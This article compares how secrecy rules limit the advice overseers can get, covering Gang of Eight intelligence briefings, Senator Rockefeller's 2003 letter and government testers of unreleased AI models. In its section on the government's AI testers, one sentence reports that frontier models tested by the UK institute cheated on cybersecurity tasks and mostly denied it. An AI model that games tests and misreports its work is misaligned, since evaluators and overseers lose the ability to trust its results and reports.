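# Limits on consulting staff and outside experts in secret intelligence briefings and AI model testing

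## What consultation limits are and whom they bind

A consultation limit is any rule, contract term or custom that stops an overseer from taking secret material to staff, lawyers, colleagues or outside experts for advice. The overseer still sees the material and has to judge it, but without some or all of the people who would normally help.

Limits on consultation can arise in both secret intelligence briefings and AI model testing. A United States senator who is told about a secret intelligence program may be barred from asking a lawyer whether it is legal. Senator Jay Rockefeller was in that position in July 2003, when he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney to complain of his "inability to consult staff or counsel" about a surveillance program, in a letter quoted in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014). A government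 tester may face a similar limit when a company shares an unreleased AI model under confidentiality terms. If the tester gets a worrying result, whether they may ask a university biologist what it means depends on terms that the companies and the government have largely not published.

### Why overseers depend on other people

Members of Congress are generalists. A senator on the intelligence committee also votes on taxes, farming and highways, and few senators have ever run a wiretap or argued a surveillance case in court. Members therefore rely on committee staff to read documents, interview officials and notice what a briefing left out, and on the committee's lawyers to work out whether a program is legal. Staff also handle more work than any member could do alone. When the House and Senate intelligence committees jointly investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, their staff reviewed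 almost 500,000 pages and conducted about 300 interviews, according to Adler and colleagues.

Help also matters during the briefing itself. Jane Harman, once the senior Democrat on the House committee, compared intelligence briefings to a game of 20 questions, in which members get a useful answer only if they ask precisely the right question. Mike Rogers, a former Republican chair of the same committee, later put the number at 100. Both remarks appear in *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, which recommends that each committee member have a staffer as a confidential sounding board. A member is unlikely to ask the right question about the bulk collection of email records if no one has ever explained how it works.

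AI testers know more about their subject than most senators know about surveillance, but they can also lack expertise they need. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves), told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). When the task is in biology or network intrusion, a specialist has to read those intermediate steps, and a small testing team may not have the right one.

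### Classification, "need to know" and the two Gangs

Classification is the US government's system for marking information as secret. An official assigns a level (confidential, secret or top secret) based on how much damage they expect an unauthorized disclosure to cause. To see the material, a person needs a security clearance for that level and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires this particular information. For the most sensitive programs, someone must also "read in" the person, which means giving them formal permission to know about that one program.

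Many congressional staffers hold clearances. In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight*, the law professor Kathleen Clark (2011) writes that for decades congressional leaders went along when the executive branch insisted on keeping certain intelligence from staff, even those with high-level clearances. A decision about who needs to know keeps these cleared staffers out, and by Clark's account the executive branch makes that decision.

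*Kathleen Clark on the “Right to Counsel” in Intelligence Oversight*, a post on the legal blog Point of Order, describes an odd case of the same problem. During an inquiry into former Representative Duke Cunningham, the House intelligence committee found a computer disk in his classified file, had no equipment to read it, and asked an intelligence agency for help. The agency took the disk and then refused to let the committee see the files, saying the committee was not cleared for them.

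Two groups of legislators receive the most restricted briefings. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report, lists the membership of both. The Gang of Eight consists of the party leaders of the House and Senate and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. Federal law lets the President limit notice of an especially sensitive covert action to these eight. (A covert action is a government activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged.) The Gang of Four consists of only the committee chairs and ranking members, whom officials brief by custom rather than under a statute.

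A secret program can be known to very few people for a long time. In October 2001 President Bush authorized what became known as the President's Surveillance Program, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted communications and collected phone and email records in bulk without court orders. A year later, according to Adler and colleagues, 13 of the 15 members of the Senate intelligence committee and 18 of the 20 members of the House intelligence committee did not know about the interception.

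### The government's AI testers

In AI model testing, the people in the overseer's position work mostly for small government testing bodies. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden created by executive order in 2023. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

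The third name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains the order's terms. The press was using the new abbreviation by October 12, for instance in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The names all refer to the same body, which made its testing agreements of May 2026 when it was called CAISI.

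The center cannot require companies to submit models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. According to Associated Press figures, its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

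In pre-deployment testing, people from outside an AI company examine its model before the company releases it. The company gives the testers access, often to a version with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. With the safeguards in place, testers would learn more about what the model refuses than about what it can do. The testers set the model tasks in areas such as computer intrusion or biology and study how far it gets, and the company may change the product in response.

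By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement covers new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. A tester in those environments may therefore owe secrecy both to the company, under its agreement, and to the government, under the classification rules. Evaluators from elsewhere in government can also take part, and can give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that CAISI convenes.

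The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the UK AI Safety Institute, does comparable work for the British government. The two institutes ran a joint pre-deployment test under their earlier names, according to NIST's website. More recently, the British institute tested five frontier models (the most capable of their time) for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute also publishes technical guidance on evaluation, which Daws (2026) covers in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

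### Limits that can come separately

People tend to describe a restricted briefing as one package. It is really several conditions, and whoever controls the secret can impose any of them without the others:

- who may attend the briefing or take part in the test
- whether those present may take notes
- whether they may receive documents and keep them
- whether they may consult their own staff or counsel
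- whether they may talk to fellow overseers
- whether they may consult outside experts

Gang of Four briefings have often combined most of these limits. Vicki Divoll, a former counsel to the Senate intelligence committee, wrote in a passage quoted by the Point of Order blog that the four get nothing in writing, are told not to take notes, often have no staff with them and may discuss the material only with one another. Harman listed similar limits in a January 2006 letter to President Bush, cited by the Congressional Research Service: no notes, no advice from counsel and no discussion with committee colleagues. Both women criticized the practice, so their lists are better evidence of how recipients experienced the briefings than of a written rule.

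The conditions vary in practice. Selected staff sat in on the Gang of Four briefings about the CIA's harsh interrogation methods, according to the same blog, so four-member briefings need not exclude staff. The limits on fellow overseers and staff had both loosened by May 2006, when the Bush administration widened access to the surveillance program. All members of the Senate intelligence committee and three staff members got some access, but the lawyer for the Democratic minority did not, as Adler and colleagues record.

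The conditions also affect each other. A senator who may talk to counsel but has no notes or documents can only repeat the government's legal argument from memory, so the lawyer has to assess a paraphrase. If the senator may keep the legal opinion, the lawyer can check its citations. Excluding staff from the room matters much less if the senator may brief them afterwards. How useful advice is to an overseer therefore depends on whom they may consult and what notes or documents they have.

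The limits for AI testing are only partly specified. Evaluators from across government may participate in CAISI's evaluations, so attendance and consultation with fellow testers are at least partly open. The NIST announcement contains no terms on notes, documents or outside experts. This omission leaves those questions open and does not imply a ban.

### Seeking advice and warning the public

A limit on seeking advice differs from a limit on telling the public. Telling one chosen adviser keeps the secret within a known group, because the adviser can hold a clearance or sign the same secrecy agreement as the overseer. A public warning would also reach the foreign government or rival company that the secrecy is meant to keep out.

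Senator Bob Graham had staff to advise him but could not tell the public what was in a redacted chapter of his own inquiry's report. He co-led the joint inquiry into September 11, which had a large staff to help him judge the evidence. The executive branch redacted a 28-page chapter from the published report. In 2003 Graham asked the Senate committee's two leaders, one of whom was Rockefeller, to seek its release, but they declined, citing possible harm to sources, methods and open investigations. A limit of this kind also shuts out uncleared outside experts as a side effect, since showing them the pages would be a disclosure too.

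The opposite case, someone free to speak publicly but not to seek advice, hardly exists in pure form, because a person who may publish everything can seek lawyers' advice by publishing. Rockefeller's position in the spring of 2006 comes closest. The program was public knowledge, and he was criticizing it on the Senate floor. He had also released his 2003 objections after the NSA's former director confirmed that they contained no classified information. The minority's counsel still had no access to the program. The fit is imperfect because Rockefeller could not publicly reveal the program's remaining secrets either, but he could make his objection public well before he could discuss the details with that lawyer.

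In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected him from prosecution for it, as Just Security, a national security law site, recounts. By the same reasoning, a member of the Gang of Eight could disclose a secret program in a hearing without facing prosecution, even though the conditions of the briefing barred the member from consulting the committee's lawyer privately. The disclosure would still be unauthorized, and few members would want to test the immunity.

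CAISI, which tests AI models, has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, the Associated Press reported. The halt in publication doesn't show whom the center's staff may ask for advice.

### Why anyone imposes such limits

One reason for secrecy is that a leak about an operation in progress can get people killed or warn the target. When Congress revisited the Gang of Eight rules in 1991, negotiators from the two chambers wrote that officials should use such briefings only for covert actions of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. Another argument for restricted briefings is that the realistic alternative is often no briefing. In 1980 President Carter told the intelligence committees nothing in advance of an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because he feared disclosure. The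 Congressional Research Service quotes the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, who then suggested notifying a smaller group in future so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

It is less clear how far this justifies excluding a cleared lawyer. Clark compiled a history of congressional disclosures and concluded that the main danger is members of Congress, not their staff. That supports briefing only a few members, but it counts against singling out staff. It isn't conclusive, because staff who never hear the most sensitive secrets have had no chance to leak them.

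AI companies also have a commercial reason to limit consultation. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and competitors would like to know what it can do and how it was built. Test results can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model without safeguards helped with a pathogen or broke into a network could serve as instructions. Even a question to an outside expert, such as a virologist, can reveal sensitive information if it includes exactly what the model wrote. Bayh's argument also applies to some extent. The US agreements are voluntary, so a company that expected its secrets to spread could withhold its next model from the testers until after release.

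## How Gang of Eight briefings work and where their limits come from

Federal law sets out which members of Congress the President must tell about a covert action, when, and with what documents. It has no rule on whether those members may take notes or consult a lawyer. The limits on both appear to come from custom and from executive branch officials insisting on them, so committee leaders may have more freedom to share what they learn than they have usually used.

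### From the finding to later changes

Under section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a covert action begins with a "finding", in which the President determines that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing. If there is no time for that, someone must make a written record of the President's decision at once, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. It must name each government agency that will take a significant part and state whether any outside party will. It cannot approve something that has already happened. It also cannot approve anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute, which a member of Congress will often need a lawyer to check.

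Normally the President reports the finding in writing to the full House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. Under section 3093(c)(2), the President may instead report only to the Gang of Eight if the President determines that limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The President may also include other congressional leaders.

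A restricted notice comes with its own paperwork:

- The chair of each intelligence committee gets a copy of the finding, signed by the President.
- The President must give written reasons for limiting access.
- The other members of the two committees learn that a finding exists and that only the eight have seen it, and they get a general description.
- The President keeps a record of which members received the finding and when.

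Two of the eight should therefore have the finding itself. Former Senate counsel Vicki Divoll described briefings with nothing in writing, but she was referring to the Gang of Four. Their briefings mostly cover programs that are not covert actions and so have no finding.

Within 180 days, the President must either give every member of both committees access to the finding or explain in writing why the limit is still essential. A 2013 report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes this explanation as going to all committee members, but under the text of the statute it goes only to the eight. Each new explanation starts another 180 days, and the law doesn't limit how many times a President may do this. A President could therefore deny the other committee members access for years without ever giving them the reasons.

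The eight must also receive written notice of any significant change to the operation. To decide whether a change is significant, the President must consider whether it would risk lives, expand the agencies' authority, cost a lot of money, expose intelligence sources or damage diplomatic relations. For example, if a propaganda campaign turned into a program to arm fighters, the President should notify the eight before the fighting starts.

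A President may also give no advance notice to anyone in Congress. In that case the President must later "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service reads this to mean that a President who does not notify the Gang of Eight beforehand must notify the full committees afterwards, and cannot limit that notice to the eight.

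### No veto, and some influence over money

Congress cannot block a covert action by refusing to approve it. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in the 1980 law to make that clear. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the neighboring section 3091 still allows intelligence activities to begin without committee approval. The eight can object, and some observers think an administration would hesitate to proceed if all of them did.

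The eight also have some influence over funding. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a contingency reserve that Congress fills each year. The agency can draw on the reserve without seeking approval for each operation, but it has to return to Congress for more money. The Congressional Research Service suggests that if the eight wanted an operation to end, they could press the intelligence committees not to refill the reserve. Congress can also deny money for a particular activity, which bars the agencies from spending other funds on it.

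Both methods require votes from members who have seen, at most, a general description of the operation. The eight would have to tell them more before asking them to cut off its funding. The eight's influence over funding therefore depends partly on whether they are allowed to share what they know.

### How Congress built the procedure

Restricted briefings are older than the intelligence committees, which Congress created in 1976 and 1977. *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012), a Congressional Research Service study, cites histories of the earlier period that describe oral, often cursory briefings for committee chairs, ranking members, and one or two senior staff members. The custom therefore did not originally exclude all staff.

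The Gang of Eight dates from 1980, after President Carter tried to rescue the American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. He insisted that any member who leaked the plan "would be hung up by his thumbs". Other members sympathized with Carter, and a senior Republican on the committee argued that telling each additional person made deaths more likely. Bayh suggested notifying a special subcommittee of five or seven members. Congress adopted his idea of a smaller group but chose the eight leaders instead.

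The Senate report on the 1980 bill described the committee leaders, whom the President could consult in advance, as having "special expertise and responsibility in intelligence matters". The law made no provision for advisers, perhaps partly because Congress saw the leaders themselves as the experts.

The Iran-Contra affair showed how little an informal agreement on reporting covert actions could guarantee. The Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The Senate committee had an informal agreement with the director of central intelligence, William Casey, on how he would report covert actions. In 1986 they added a requirement that the committee be notified before an ongoing operation first supplied significant military equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), they reportedly did so several months after President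 Reagan had already signed a finding that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran.

When Congress rewrote the law on covert action in 1991, its negotiators put the "risk to life" standard for restricted notice in their explanatory statement, not in the statute. They also expected the executive branch to limit knowledge within its own ranks just as strictly. They understood "timely" notice to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that deadline, but he claimed a constitutional power to withhold notice for longer.

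In 2009, the House intelligence committee made the most serious attempt to take the decision away from the President. It voted to remove the Gang of Eight provision from the law and have each intelligence committee write its own procedures. All committee members would generally hear about covert actions unless their committee chose to limit a briefing. On July 8, the Obama White House strongly objected and warned that the President's senior advisers would recommend a veto. It defended the existing practice as part of a decades-old tradition of "comity between the branches." The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, pointed out that the tradition went back only to 1980 and that Congress had already adjusted it once.

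The Senate committee left the Gang of Eight in place and proposed tighter reporting rules. The House accepted the Senate's version, which became law in October 2010. That law introduced the requirements for written reasons, written notice of significant changes and a review within 180 days. It also added the notice and general description for other committee members, and made explicit that the committees can ask for the legal basis of a covert action, subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods. None of these amendments gave the eight a right to bring a lawyer or keep notes.

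### Where the limits on notes and counsel come from

Rollins and Lange concluded that "arguably" no statutory provision restricts whether or how the leaders of the intelligence committees pass on to their committee members what they learn from Gang of Four and Gang of Eight notices. They added that apparently no statute sets procedures for giving cleared staff access either. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) states the same conclusion without the word "arguably".

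The Congressional Research Service's 2023 update of the same report, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, does not include the passage in its discussion of restricted notices. A change in the law cannot explain the omission, because Congress made only technical corrections to section 3093 between the two versions. The conclusion also covers only sharing by the four committee leaders with members of their own committees, not with outside experts.

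The sponsors of the 1980 law expected this kind of sharing. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said the full committees would learn about an operation "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate". He expected the committees to write procedures for this. According to the 2013 Congressional Research Service report, the rules they later adopted do not appear to cover Gang of Eight notices in general, and any procedures that do exist seem to have come about because the executive branch insisted on them.

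In a letter to President Bush dated January 4, 2006, Jane Harman complained that Gang of Eight members could not keep notes, consult counsel or talk to committee colleagues about what they heard (Harman, 2006). She had been in the group since 2003, so she knew how the briefings worked. But she cited no rule for these limits and did not say who had imposed them.

Rollins and Lange report that Silvestre Reyes, a former chair of the House intelligence committee, complained that he could not have legal counsel or subject experts with him at restricted briefings under President George W. Bush, because the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots". His complaint was about who could attend, so it doesn't show whether he could have consulted the same people afterwards.

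Other leaders have decided for themselves what to share. Bayh recalled that when the Carter administration told him things it would not tell the full committee, he and Vice Chairman Barry Goldwater shared some of them with the committee and kept others to themselves. In the House, the chair and ranking member have reportedly agreed at times to inform their party leaders. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded from the research service's findings that the bar on sharing looked more like a convention than a binding requirement. It added that the 2009 House proposal might have been unnecessary, since the leaders could already do much of what it was meant to allow.

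This argument works better for committee members than for staff. Harman noted that members of the intelligence committees hold the highest security clearances. But according to Kathleen Clark, the executive branch decides whether even a cleared staff lawyer has a "need to know". Section 3093 does not prohibit a chair from briefing a cleared lawyer whom officials have not read in. However, the research service's finding of no statutory bar does not settle whether the chair would be making an unauthorized disclosure under the classification system or congressional security rules. Section 3091 requires each house to adopt rules protecting classified information, after consulting the director of national intelligence.

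In at least one related law, a 1991 provision on Americans missing or captured in military actions, Congress directed the intelligence committees to share certain information, on request, with other members and "appropriately cleared staff". Section 3093 contains nothing similar, so staff excluded from a Gang of Eight briefing cannot claim a right of access, even though the member who attended may be free to tell colleagues.

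### Why the surveillance program did not fit the procedure

Harman's main argument in 2006 was that the law required the administration to brief the full committees about the NSA's surveillance program. The Gang of Eight exception applies to covert actions, which by legal definition exclude activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. The surveillance program existed to collect communications, so on her reading the administration was violating its general duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed."

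The White House disagreed. "We believe that Congress was briefed appropriately," spokeswoman Dana Perino said, according to CBS News' *Key Dem*. Administration officials said they had briefed the appropriate members more than a dozen times. Two weeks after Harman's letter, a Congressional Research Service memo found the limited briefings "inconsistent with the law", according to beSpacific's *Limited Congressional Briefings on NSA Spying “Inconsistent With the Law”*. In 2009 the new director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, and the new CIA director, Leon Panetta, also told the Senate that the program was not a covert action, though neither had access to the classified details yet.

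The law gives officials some room to restrict briefings about intelligence collection. They must inform the committees only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Panetta and James Clapper, a later director of national intelligence, cited this language to justify briefing only the committee leaders in unusual cases. Clapper thought it gave him latitude over how, but not whether, to inform the committees. Panetta said he would try to agree with the leaders on when to inform their full committees. Even on this reading, the clause does not seem to justify keeping most committee members uninformed for more than four years, as happened with the surveillance program.

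A program outside the covert action procedure also lacks its protections. It needs no finding, so the chairs receive no signed copy, and section 3093's requirements for written reasons and a 180-day review do not apply. The intelligence agencies' own directive generally calls for written notices and requires a written follow-up to an oral one. Yet as of 2019, the Congressional Research Service described Gang of Four briefings as having no written record or notetaking. The 2023 edition of its report adds that officials also use Gang of Eight notices for sensitive activities other than covert action, a use the statute does not address. The 2010 reforms would therefore do little for a senator who learns of a new surveillance program through such a notice.

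### How much a briefed member can do

Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee when Harman wrote her letter, thought his colleagues were exaggerating their helplessness. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told *The Hill* in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. He said he had complained to President Bush at least once and gotten a policy changed. Supporters of restricted briefings also argue that members who cannot discuss the details with staff can still take concerns to the President or congressional leaders.

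Arlen Specter, another Republican, had a different experience of the Gang of Eight, which he belonged to in the mid-1990s as chair of the Senate intelligence committee. In June 2006 he was chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), which was trying to investigate the surveillance program, and he wrote to Vice President Cheney that "even that group gets very little information". Bill Clinton was president when Specter belonged to the group, and Specter accused both Clinton and Bush of ignoring the legal duty to keep the full committees informed.

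The two accounts are compatible because Hoekstra was describing what a member can do after spotting a problem, while Specter was describing how little information members have to help them spot one. Hoekstra's example shows that an objection can work, at least when it comes from a senior member of the President's own party. But a member has to know enough to object to something specific, and some problems are hard to see without technical or legal help. When Rockefeller objected directly to the White House in 2003, one of his complaints was that he lacked such help.

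Specter also had a stake in arguing that the intelligence committees knew too little, because it supported his request that the administration give information to his own committee. Still, he was criticizing an administration of his own party based on briefings he had received, which makes his account harder to dismiss as partisan.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The procedure in section 3093 has not changed since the debate over the 2010 reforms, apart from some technical corrections and a 2014 requirement that the President plan for leaks. The official text that the Government Publishing Office certified in April 2026 lists no amendment after December 2023. Recent disputes have mostly been about whether Congress gets information at all.

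Before the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration reportedly informed the Republican leaders of the two intelligence committees but not their Democratic counterparts, Mark Warner and Jim Himes. *Dem Intel Leaders Not Briefed Before Strike, but GOP Was* (Mack, 2025) attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. The strikes were an open military operation, and the definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, so leaving out the Democrats did not in itself breach section 3093. It does show how easily officials can depart from a bipartisan custom that no statute requires.

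A few days later, someone leaked an early intelligence assessment that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The administration responded by limiting what it posted on the secure network where lawmakers read classified material, according to The Daily Beast's *Dems Rage Against Trump’s Block on Intel After Massive Iran Leak*. Himes objected that the law requires the administration to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed.

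A 2026 Reuters investigation, carried in The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*, reported that lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, in the days after the June 2025 strikes and again after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter and reported that Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Her office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, and her successor, Jay Clayton, has since resumed those briefings. The interruptions to the reports were a broader problem than a limit on consultation, because both members and the staff who would normally help them interpret the reports lost access.

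Gang of Eight briefings continued in 2026. Officials briefed the group on January 5, after Maduro's capture, and on February 24, before the US and Israel attacked Iran later that week. Just before the attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to phone all eight members and reached seven, according to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*. News accounts of these briefings do not establish whether members could take notes or consult counsel, so it's unclear how much of Harman's description still applies.

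A case from February 2026 shows that staff can sometimes see material that initially goes only to the Gang of Eight. The intelligence agencies' inspector general gave the group a classified whistleblower complaint filed nine months earlier. His office confirmed to Newsday (2026) that some lawmakers and their staff had read copies. But the complaint was heavily redacted, and when members asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege. Warner and Himes called the refusal unprecedented in a letter published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Those members could discuss the complaint with the staff who had read it, but neither group could check it against the original report.

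## Senator Rockefeller's 2003 letter to Vice President Cheney

On July 17, 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on the President's Surveillance Program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, saying that he could not judge what he had heard. Cheney never replied. After the program became public in December 2005, the Bush administration cited its briefings of Rockefeller and other congressional leaders as a sign that Congress had accepted it. Rockefeller released the letter to show that he had not accepted the program.

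### The briefings of January and July 2003

Rockefeller became vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, the senior minority post, in January 2003. Officials briefed him on the program that month and again on July 17, according to the 2014 review by Adler and colleagues, which draws on his and his staff's recollections. emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), a blog post based partly on a declassified list of briefings, dates the first briefing to January 29. Three other members of Congress attended: Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, and the two leaders of the House intelligence committee, Porter Goss and Jane Harman.

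Harman later said officials warned the group that al Qaeda would change how it communicated if it learned of the program. She said they also assured her that the program was legal and that the most senior people in the Justice Department reviewed it every 45 to 60 days.

The January date conflicts with what Rockefeller's office said in 2005. Its press statement, reproduced in AMERICAblog's *Bush lied during his press conference when he said Congress had approved* (2005), called July 17 "the day he first learned" of the program. His staff also said that no one had briefed him before the day he met Cheney, UPI reported. The January date is probably right, because it comes from the government's list, which officials did not release until May 2006. If so, Rockefeller waited almost six months before putting his concerns in writing. He may have learned less at the first briefing, but as of 2008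 he had given no public account of it.

Only the four committee leaders attended the July meeting, though people often call it a Gang of Eight briefing. Harman and Rockefeller's staff both used that name for the briefings they received. The first known briefing on this program for all eight members took place on March 10, 2004.

### How he wrote the letter

After the July briefing, Rockefeller talked to Chris Mellon, the committee's minority staff director, without telling him what the briefing had covered. Mellon could presumably advise him on how to raise an objection with the White House, but could not advise him on whether the program was legal or how it worked.

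The administration had not kept Mellon out of every sensitive program. According to Adler and colleagues, he was among the staff at a CIA briefing on interrogation on February 4, 2003. It therefore seems unlikely that officials excluded him from the surveillance program because they thought he would leak. A simpler explanation appears in a March 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, later leaked by Edward Snowden. The White House controlled who knew about the program, and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, needed its approval to brief any member of Congress.

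Rockefeller then wrote to Cheney by hand. James Risen, one of the two *New York Times* reporters who later revealed the program, gave a reason in his 2006 book *State of War*, which Adler and colleagues quote. Risen wrote that Rockefeller had told the White House he planned to send a letter of objection, and officials answered that he had to write it himself. If Risen was right, Rockefeller could not have an aide draft or type the letter, in which he complained that he was unable to consult aides.

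In the letter's final sentence, which emptywheel reproduces, Rockefeller told Cheney he was keeping a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as a record. He could not show the copy to colleagues, but he could later use it to prove what he had written and when.

Rockefeller told NBC News in 2005 that he had no idea whether Cheney had seen the letter (*A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*). Cheney's office seems to have received it, because Cheney later claimed that Rockefeller had lost his copy and had to ask the office for another.

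A company that raised legal questions about the program that summer did get an answer. In June 2003, according to the NSA inspector general's draft, lawyers for a communications company helping the agency asked for a written opinion from the attorney general that the program was lawful. On August 8, three weeks after Rockefeller's letter, the attorney general wrote back that it was and directed the company to comply. But in April, when another company's general counsel wanted to consult outside lawyers, the NSA had given up on working with that company rather than let more people learn of the program.

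### What the letter argued

Rockefeller told Cheney, "I am neither a technician nor an attorney". He added that the security restrictions, and his inability to consult staff or counsel "on my own", left him unable to "fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He lacked the expertise to judge the program himself, and the administration would not let him consult people who had it.

The words "on my own" matter because Rockefeller had access to the government's experts. The NSA draft lists him among the members whose questions about the program the agency answered, but those answers came from the people running it. In the letter he asked for the ability to draw on "independent legal or technical expertise". Harman had heard that the Justice Department regularly reviewed the program, but without her own lawyer she could not test how good those reviews were.

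The briefing reminded Rockefeller of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project led by John Poindexter to search large collections of data for signs of terrorism. According to emptywheel, the Senate voted that same week to block the project's funding. To know whether the NSA was doing something similar, Rockefeller would have needed an engineer to explain what the agency could learn from records of calls and emails, and then a lawyer to work out whether the Senate's funding ban would apply. His suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA program did collect such records in bulk, but the government has not released an account of what officials told him about the bulk collection.

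Rockefeller withheld his endorsement of the program but did not write that it was illegal or that it should stop. This was weaker than opposing the program and easier to ignore. He also did not ask Cheney to clear a particular lawyer or staff member, or to show him the Justice Department's legal opinions. The lack of a reply shows that Cheney ignored a complaint, but a refusal of a specific request would have been better evidence that the White House was determined to keep advisers out.

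Harman's experience suggests how much a lawyer might have helped. On December 17, 2005, the day President Bush confirmed the program's existence, she felt free to consult legal experts and within a day had phoned a former CIA general counsel. She had attended briefings for almost three years, but by her account this call gave her the "first inkling" that the program did not comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law governing wiretaps of this kind. Harman wrote this in 2008 to rebut a charge that she had changed her position because of the publicity, so she had reason to stress how little she had understood. The *Times* had also just reported that the program operated without court orders.

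### The briefings as evidence of support

On March 10, 2004, the White House called in all eight leaders at short notice because the Justice Department was refusing to certify that part of the program was legal. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the lawmakers rejected the idea of emergency legislation but recommended continuing the program despite the department's opposition. Rockefeller called Gonzales's account "untruthful". A spokesman for Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, said that most of those present had supported continuing but she had not. The government has released no record of the discussion.

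The next day, Hayden had to decide whether to keep running the program without the attorney general's signature. According to the NSA draft, he gave three reasons for going ahead: the members of Congress he had briefed the day before were supportive, he knew the program was valuable, and the NSA's own lawyers had concluded that it was legal. One of his reasons for proceeding despite the Justice Department's objection was therefore the support of leaders who could not consult counsel about the legal dispute.

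This is Hayden's own recollection, in an unfinished report. Pelosi's account supports his description of the mood of the meeting but not his claim of unanimity, and neither account shows what Rockefeller said.

Hayden also told investigators that no member of Congress had ever suggested stopping the program, according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, which several agencies' inspectors general published in 2009. He may well have been right, since Rockefeller's letter doesn't suggest it either. But by Rockefeller's account, members could not evaluate the program. They therefore had little basis for demanding its end, and the lack of such a suggestion is weak evidence that they thought it was legal.

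The administration made a similar argument in public after the *Times* revealed the program in mid-December 2005. In his radio address on December 17, President Bush said that officials had briefed leaders in Congress more than a dozen times. His number was about right. *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006) reports the government's list of 30 briefings, half held before the disclosure and half in the five months after it. The inspectors general counted 17 before the disclosure.

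A total for Congress is a poor guide to what any one member heard. The dates published by emptywheel and by Adler and colleagues suggest that Rockefeller attended five briefings in almost three years before the disclosure. Harry Reid, who became the Senate Democratic leader in 2005, said he had received one, which left out important details. Bob Graham, Rockefeller's predecessor as the committee's senior Democrat, remembered hearing about changes to international surveillance but nothing about spying on individuals inside the United States. "It seemed fairly mechanical," he said in CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*.

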